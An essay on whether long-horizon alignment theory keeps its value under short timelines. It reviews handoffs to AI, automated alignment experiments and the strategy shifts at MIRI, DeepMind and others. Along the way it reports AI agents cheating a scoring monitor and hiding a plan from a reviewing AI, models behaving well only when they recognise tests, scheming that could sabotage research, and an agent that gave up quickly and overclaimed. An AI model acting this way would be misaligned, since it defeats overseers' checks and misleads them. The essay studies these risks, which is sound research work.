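In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory is useful, because people can put it in an AI's instructions. He expects AI systems to help with alignment research, and perhaps to do it alone, at some point before AI takes off. Somebody will then have to choose what they work on, and people can more easily direct AI towards a line of research that someone has already described. If nobody has worked on agent foundations,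 people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI to continue it and judge whether it is worth continuing. Nesov concludes that researchers should make as much progress as possible in the years or months they have left, even on theories that people alone could not make practical for decades. He was thinking mainly of agent foundations and decision theory. Research on controlling language models or reading their internals could plausibly be useful soon, so the case for it doesn't depend on this argument.

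The argument applies even if AI arrives early. In the earlier calculations, an unfinished theory was worth something in that case only if engineers could use its partial results. On Nesov's view, the AI that continues the theory can use them too.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that someone preparing a theory for AI systems to finish should work differently from someone who expects people to finish it. If an AI company's leaders don't respect the theory, they are unlikely to give it to their AI researchers, and the work will probably be wasted. He therefore thought theorists should put a lot of effort into making their work credible and getting wide agreement on how it would reduce risk. He acknowledged that AI agents might recognize the theory's value and persuade the leaders, or have enough freedom not to need permission.

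He also thought theorists should get ready to supervise AI. For a while, agents may be very good at running experiments but poor at managing research, and companies may want human experts to oversee many of them. A theorist with no recognised credentials or contacts would be less likely to get such a job. Finally, Jurkovic suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. He noticed that this could conflict with his first suggestion, because working software is a good way to impress people. The researcher might follow his advice by putting off any software for inspecting models and using the time to write up her definitions and have them criticised.

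### Who will have the models and the computing power?

Wentworth thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would decide what AI systems worked on. No company had a lasting lead, and new models reached the public quickly. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outsiders could use a nearly state-of-the-art model to work on whatever they liked. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well and worry less about persuading company leaders.

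Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would still have far more computing power than outsiders. Once AI could automate research, he expected companies to use more of that power themselves and sell less. Outsiders might finish a theory sooner than they could today and still be too late, because dangerous AI would also arrive sooner. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research. He also thought building models and using them take different skills, so it would make economic sense for some companies to keep selling access.

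Thane Ruthenis described how public access might end anyway. A company might stop selling a model very useful for cyberattacks, or sell it only to large, vetted customers. It might also earn more by keeping the model and starting businesses with it. And if progress accelerated enough, being 90 days behind the leaders could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Some automated safety research is cheap. In an experiment described below, the AI cost roughly $4 an hour. But OpenAI produced hundreds of mathematical results in October with a model it had not released, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. And when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on unsolved research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they couldn't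 use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction might affect a theorist who wanted to test a theory on large models, though it might not affect one who wanted only proofs.

### How much of the value would be lost?

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI than nothing. But he estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, though he gave no calculation for this figure. His main reason was that time spent on theory can't be used for monitoring current models, or for policy and coordination.

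He also doubted that agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, giving the research to AI could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to pass on less material of higher quality, perhaps about methods and ways of checking results. Nesov can't easily dismiss this worry, because his argument works only if AI follows what people have written, and AI might follow a mistaken theory just as faithfully.

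Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists would welcome an argument that keeps their work relevant when time is short. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it isn't evidence that it is wrong.

### Can people trust the AI that does the work?

Another commenter, Kabir Kumar, thought Nesov was assuming that an AI that could help a lot with this research would have few aims of its own. Someone replied that current systems fit that description. The reply was more convincing in April 2025 than after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A commenter called Haiku went further, arguing that the AI that people want help from is misaligned and becomes less willing to accept correction as it gets more powerful.

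Using AI to solve alignment seems circular if people must solve alignment before they can trust the AI. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people can avoid this problem by first aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP and then use its help. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves.

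Such an AI could still need human supervision. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for a later stage, when people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good. Nesov's handoff is much more modest, because people could give an unfinished theory to AI and still check every result.

Carlsmith sees three main ways this could fail. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AI might be scheming (secretly seeking power) and so sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Or people might not give the project enough time, data, computing power or staff.

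Good research is easier to recognise in some subjects than in others. It is easiest to recognise when the goal is to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, as in much of the work on making AI more capable. Carlsmith puts ordinary science next, where people can test predictions against data, and he includes mathematics because people can reliably check proofs. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, is the hardest to judge because people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. They have a much worse record of reaching agreement in these subjects.

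The researcher's theory involves both mathematics, such as checking whether a proof is valid, and conceptual research, such as judging whether the proof's definition of "goal" captures what matters about a dangerous machine.

Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on how a model trained on easily checked tasks behaves on tasks that people can't check. This order is sensible, but AI would take over conceptual research last, when the least time remained, which is a reason for people to work on the concepts now.

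AI may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, and can usually recover from a failure and try again. People can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Capabilities research might therefore remain easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

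### Errors that nobody notices

Automated research could mislead people even if no AI is scheming. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. A similar mistake in alignment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovered the error.

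Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in research by AI. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Copies of the same model may also repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if the only possible error is an assumption they all share.

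Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing is one of the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider especially hard to supervise. This gives some support to Nesov's wish to rely less on AI's judgement about direction, but Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable here too.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

AI can already do some alignment research well when a computer can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, shared their results and tried to improve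 a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip.

On each benchmark, a method was scored by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such fractions, so they couldn't do well by neglecting one benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. Chen and colleagues hid the test questions and one further benchmark from the agents. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark.

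They then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. But it does show that AI can search through possible methods cheaply.

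The experiment also bears on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, but this was a weak test of human direction because the benchmarks already set the agents' goal. The agents in both groups had also read the same human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on excessive agreement with users, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This comparison had only one run in each condition, but it suggests that earlier human research may be useful to AI even when specific instructions add nothing.

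The agents also tended to copy whatever approach dominated the literature. For excessive agreement with users, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. If agents treated a theory the same way, they might continue the researcher's work faithfully, as Nesov hopes, or entrench her mistakes, as Charbel-Raphaël fears. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI judged new enough. In a later behavioural test, the resulting method did much better on power-seeking and worse on agreement with users.

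A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and some had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that their results may not extend to research without a clear score.

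These results also affect the case for near-term work. If AI can find training methods for $4 an hour, a person who spends two years looking for one adds less. This applies less to the researcher's deception test, because Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks on which AI then tries to improve scores.

### AI researchers without a score

AI did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had worked on the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in a model's input data that may make the model unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for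 the AI itself and further credits for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%.

The agents did all the engineering for the research, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "huge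 leap" from a few failed attempts.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

This result is discouraging for slow theoretical research, which may go through many failed attempts before one works. An agent that gave up so quickly might report that the researcher's theory was impossible after barely trying to develop it. People would need to tell the agent what evidence would justify abandoning an approach, then check that it had followed the instruction.

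But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but both models are older than Astra. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

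### What has AI proved?

The strongest evidence that AI could finish part of a theory comes from mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solved long-standing problems or made substantial progress on them. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress worth publishing on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

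OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

About 42% of the main results come with a version written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (OpenAI's repository, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). People have to check the rest, and they have already found serious errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three lacked Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI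 later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Infobae reports that Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but people still have to check that those definitions mean what they intended. For example, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless. A mismatch could be much more dangerous if a formal definition of "accepts correction" differed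 from what people meant by it.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released that proof with a Lean version. Five physicists are examining another, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics, before OpenAI releases it.

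The exponential time hypothesis is a good example of what a handoff to AI could look like. It was stated precisely enough in 1999 for anyone to work on it, and 27 years later an AI may have disproved it. According to Инк, two of the three specialists checking the disproof, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped to formulate the hypothesis. The researcher could aim to leave questions that are stated as precisely.

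AI may also be able to choose some of its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised problems, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. But a new question in an established field can build on accepted definitions, which agent foundations still lacks for some of its main ideas.

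### What should people do first?

If AI is better at proving theorems than at choosing definitions, people working on a slow theory should start with the definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues had to do both for logical induction, choosing a criterion and then proving that a program could meet it. A present-day AI might well find the proof if it were given the criterion. A criterion chosen by an AI would be harder to trust, because no proof could show that it was the right one.

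The wording of a conjecture matters when an AI is asked to prove it. An "explanation" could satisfy the Alignment Research Center's first matching sampling principle by just stating the answer, so an AI asked to prove that principle might have returned a valid but useless proof. People who write a conjecture should therefore spend time looking for ways to satisfy it without achieving what they want, and give the AI a list of the loopholes they find.

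The researcher could also collect simple cases to test her definitions. Most people would agree that a program that lets its user switch it off accepts correction in that respect, and that a program that secretly copies itself first does not. A definition that gave the wrong answer in either case would need changing. One of Nesov's commenters similarly thought that, before AI takes over, it is most important to produce a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. This favours theories whose hardest part people can tackle early.

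Some work has to start now because it depends on data that can only be collected over time. Another commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where AI may one day analyse the data, but only after people have spent years collecting it. In AI safety, someone could record how deception changes from one generation of models to the next. If companies withdraw the old models, a later AI may have no way to reconstruct that record.

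People may also want to keep some work away from AI, such as finding ways to hide information from it. In the same discussion, David Manheim thought AI could still help with such research, as long as people set a higher standard for trusting the results.

Routine proofs, software and large experiments can more easily wait. But mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong while trying to prove something with it, so the researcher can't leave all the proofs until later. She can use current AI to try proofs with each draft definition and find the bad definitions sooner.

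Suppose 8 of the theory's 20 serial years are for choosing definitions and 12 are for proofs and other work that a computer can check. If AI cut the 12 years to one, the serial work would take nine years. On Ord's forecast, the chance of finishing it in time would rise from about 43% to a little over 60%, provided others completed the rest of the programme in parallel. To go much faster, she would need AI that people could trust to choose the definitions too.

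### A rough estimate of what a handoff is worth

In scenarios where people would not finish the theory in time, the researcher can estimate the chance that a handoff to AI succeeds by multiplying three probabilities. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody gives her theory to capable AI with enough computing power. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the theory's direction is right. If it is right, there is a 40% chance that the AI produces a usable result and a company adopts it before the deadline. The chance of success is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 3%.

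The earlier example gave the theory a payoff of 600, after allowing for the chance that it would never work out. If its chance of working out was also 30%, a finished, correct theory would be worth 2,000. A 3% chance of getting that theory is worth 60, a tenth of 600. With these numbers, the handoff preserves about as much of the theory's value as Charbel-Raphaël estimated.

However, the AI might have produced an equally good theory without her. Suppose it had a 4% chance of doing so if it chose its own direction. With her work, its chance is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, so she adds 8 percentage points whenever somebody uses her theory. Since that happens a quarter of the time, her contribution is 0.25 × 0.08 × 2,000, or 40.

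Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, her deception test was worth 70, and the theory was worth at most 60 if people worked on it without AI. The handoff raises that maximum to 96. But the test is still the better choice if people have less than about a 5% chance of finishing the theory in time. If they have no chance, as in the case Nesov had in mind, the theory is worth only 40.

That figure would double to 80, more than the test's 70, if the chance that somebody uses her theory rose from 25% to 50%. This supports Jurkovic's advice about credibility. But if the chance that her direction is right were only 10%, her contribution would be zero, because the AI would do just as well choosing a direction itself. Below 10%, giving it her theory would do harm.

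The 40% chance of a result in time depends on the interval between the first AI able to do this research and the deadline. Manheim argued that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of human-level AI arrives soon, which would give that early AI more time to work on the theory. Christiano expects the interval to be months or years. If it is only a few months, an AI could finish the proofs too late for engineers to use them.

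## How have research groups changed course as forecasts shortened?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, has changed course three times since 2017. Each time, its leaders worried that AI might arrive too soon for the work they were doing, but they also had other reasons. It can be hard for researchers to tell whether their work is too slow or failing, since either way it produces little. One way to tell is to ask what the group would have done if it had expected to have another twenty years.

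### MIRI's research, 2013–2020

MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 they were working on alignment instead. Agent foundations became their main research in 2013 (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes the first change. Senior staff had come to think that AGI was more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had believed a year or two earlier, though they still thought it might well take longer. One reason was that AlphaGo had succeeded without any new conceptual breakthrough. They concluded that some slow research projects would no longer produce useful results in time, and that the first AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Paleka drew the second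 conclusion too, in his reply to Wentworth five years later.

Agent foundations research had not obviously stalled. Soares had been predicting how much progress MIRI would make in each area and then grading the result from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He gave logical uncertainty, which concerns the mathematics of belief, a 5 in both 2015 and 2016, after predicting a 3 and then a 5. He gave error tolerance, which concerns keeping an AI correctable when its designers have made mistakes, a 1 in both years after predicting a 3 each time. MIRI was grading its own work, but it is believable that logical uncertainty had advanced much faster than error tolerance, the area closest to a safeguard.

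MIRI wanted the new research to provide different foundations for building AI, so that developers could understand how a system thinks and would not have to rely on current methods of training neural networks. The work required more engineers, and MIRI kept most of it secret in case the results helped someone build AGI sooner. MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the 2020 figure paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

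By the end of 2020, Soares thought the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he says he doesn't know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was.

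MIRI's researchers might have kept going if they'd had another twenty years. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue it. But MIRI had already been disappointed with its concrete results a year earlier, so more time would not have made the project a success. Outsiders can't judge whether the shortage of time or the weak results explains the decision to stop, because most of the work is unpublished. During MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, an employee said that they personally thought the push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

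Soares wrote "largely failed" only about the project begun in 2017, though people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Garrabrant and others had continued the older agent foundations research on a smaller scale, and in 2020 MIRI counted some of it among its most interesting public work, including "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when none of the hypotheses one is considering is exactly true.

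### MIRI's move to policy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments were unwilling, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

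MIRI gave two main reasons for turning to policy. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it had expected. A *TIME* article by Yudkowsky was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan was even less likely to work.

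The expected arrival date of AGI explains only part of MIRI's decision to give up on alignment research. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years until AGI and a mean of 14.6. If the median was right, a five-year project had a better than even chance of finishing in time. To give up with that much time left, MIRI's leaders must also have thought that the research needed much longer or was on the wrong track.

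Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he no longer expected this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, so the difficulty of the problem mattered more to him than how soon advanced AI might arrive. He and Soares thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, and then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

Others at MIRI, including Lisa Thiergart, disagreed. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators and AI companies could use, such as working out how to set safety standards scientifically. She also expected to achieve more by persuading people at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

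A reader of the announcement thought people might solve alignment within ten years, and cited Einstein, Newton and Darwin as examples of sudden success. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, like the physicists who had believed in the aether. Little progress by such a small, like-minded group is therefore weak evidence either that nobody else could do better or that others would.

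MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's research and considered keeping the team as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's (2024) newsletter found the decision strange. A pause is useful because people can do something with the extra time, so an organisation that wants one has a reason to support the research a pause would allow. This is a good objection if the research might work in thirty years, but it is weaker for someone who, like Yudkowsky, doubts that people as they are now could do it at all. Even then, the commenter pointed out, more intelligent successors would presumably want as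 much earlier work as possible to build on.

The change also took time away from research. Abram Demski, a member of the team, spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with the decision and then looking for grants and jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he describes being out of work for more than a month and opening a page where readers could pay him directly. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue much the same research, and he did. He also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's work considerably, because secret projects get less feedback. If he is right, the secrecy that MIRI adopted to avoid shortening timelines may have contributed to the failure of its 2017 project.

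By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

### Resolution's attempt to speed up theory

In 2026 Demski and Garrabrant began working together again on a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit, along with Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Eisenstat may have stayed at MIRI longer than the others, since a copy of MIRI's 2026 staff page on Longterm Wiki still lists him under research.

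Resolution's Agent Foundations team has not become more optimistic about how much time is left. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's research, and in his opinion most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He thinks delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He continues with theory because gradually building the knowledge that alignment needs still has value, and because AI might speed up the work.

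Resolution is a large bet that it will. Researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded it with members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. They expect it to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had nearly 30 staff a couple of months after it began.

Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. They want to pursue many theoretical and experimental ideas at once and use AI to advance them all. They give an unusual reason for doing this work in one organization. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of exchanges. People who talk every day could find sooner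 that a partial result in one field fills a gap in another.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, agreed to fund Resolution within six weeks of the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs.

In an early project, Resolution had AI agents translate a difficult theorem from geometry, the resolution of singularities, into Lean. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that a researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, producing roughly 600,000 lines of code for an estimated $135,000 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*). At that price, all of Resolution's guaranteed money would pay for 800 such projects.

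However, the plan closely followed published mathematics, so the agents didn't have to discover the proof or decide what was worth proving. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI could complete the part of agent foundations that has been slow.

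The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new group, has treated short timelines as a reason to begin foundational work. Its founders include cryptographers, and it wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that developers can analyse before they deploy a system. RESI refers to a "limited window" for this work. Cryptographers turned vague ideas about secrecy into exact ones, but RESI would have to do something similar for superintelligence while companies are already trying to build it.

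### DeepMind's change in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network. Until recently, the team at Google DeepMind hoped eventually to reverse-engineer whole networks. In 2024 it spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe the first network's internal activity using only a few entries at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to a concept, so that they could see which concepts a model was using.

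In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the dictionary was useful for an ordinary safety task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared it with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. They built the detectors from about 4,000 examples, then tested them on requests from other sources, disguised with tricks absent from those examples. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

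They expected the dictionary to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a detector based on a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the examples. They found the opposite:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not even fit the examples it was built from.
- A detector that used about 20 entries worked on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
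- Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than one that used the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information. The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, so a detector could have learned to recognise the formatting instead of the harm.

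Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought their own result was disheartening but not a sufficient reason by itself, and they also relied on disappointing results elsewhere. For instance, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. The two groups shared two authors, so their conclusions aren't fully independent.

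One reader objected that the task was a poor test, because researchers who already had thousands of labelled examples of what they were looking for had no strong reason to expect that understanding the model would help. The objection seems fair. DeepMind's team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody knew to look for, which may be more important for detecting hidden aims.

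By December 2025 the team had changed its whole approach. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable test on current models that should show whether researchers are making progress. It tries the simplest method first. When researchers follow their curiosity instead, they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would validate what they have found.

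Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained the change with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time on the same tests. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

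This is close to what the researcher needs for her deception test, and it didn't require understanding the whole model. But subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% figure may be too low. It could also be too high if the subtraction had side effects that caused some of the misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives little weight to when AGI will arrive in explaining why it changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* assumes that the work should pay off within about ten years, and particularly values work that pays off in two to five. But the team says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks research with feedback makes faster progress. It also changed course because the more ambitious work had been disappointing and newer models had begun to show behaviour worth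 studying, such as scheming. It would therefore probably have made the change even with another twenty years to work.

The change fits the company's wider preference for safeguards that developers can apply at any time. The team thinks one more researcher is likely to do more good working on proxy tasks than on reverse-engineering, but it regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several and is not calling for ambitious interpretability to stop.

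A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that the most important discoveries could come from this kind of planning. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before thinking of them, and that requiring their ideas to work within ten years might have made them less creative. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly describes full understanding as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance. It criticizes the compromise of keeping the tools of interpretability but judging them by whether they improve a chosen score.

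DeepMind's team acknowledges that benchmark scores can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still fail against a model that lies strategically. But researchers who reject such tests need another way to find out when they are wrong. DeepMind's team spent months improving how accurately its autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, and learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

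### Bengio's two tracks

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 to pursue near-term safety work and long-term research together. His "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world and answer questions about it using probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

The short-term part of the plan is a guardrail that estimates, before another AI acts, how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high. The long-term part is a new training method intended to give stronger reasons to believe that the system's answers are honest. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Resolution also lists Scientist AI as one of the approaches it is interested in for overseeing advanced systems.

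If AI arrives early, the guardrail might be ready even though the training method is not. With more time, the better-trained system could replace the guardrail. The researcher could copy this arrangement by looking for a part of her theory that would improve her deception test within a year or two.

But having two tracks doesn't guarantee protection in both cases. A guardrail made from an ordinary language model could share the faults of the systems it supervises, and fail when they do. The longer track still needs people and money while the shorter one is producing results, and a group could easily keep improving the guardrail and never finish the training method.

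### Trying to move the deadline

In July 2026, some leaders of AI companies asked the US government to help slow AI down. They signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for US support for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Clark, the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

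The letter calls for the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown to begin. This is similar to the "off switch" MIRI had wanted two and a half years earlier. The proposed tools concern the stage when AI does much of the research on new AI, when an extra month might matter most.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and asked for "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then getting companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and then getting countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

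An extra year could make a large difference to near-term work. If the researcher's deception test takes two years and the deadline is eighteen months away, the extra year would let her finish the test and leave six months for a company to adopt it. A year might also be long enough for ARC to find out whether its agenda is failing. But an extra year would hardly help a theory that needs fifty years, or Soares's 25-year sequences of work.

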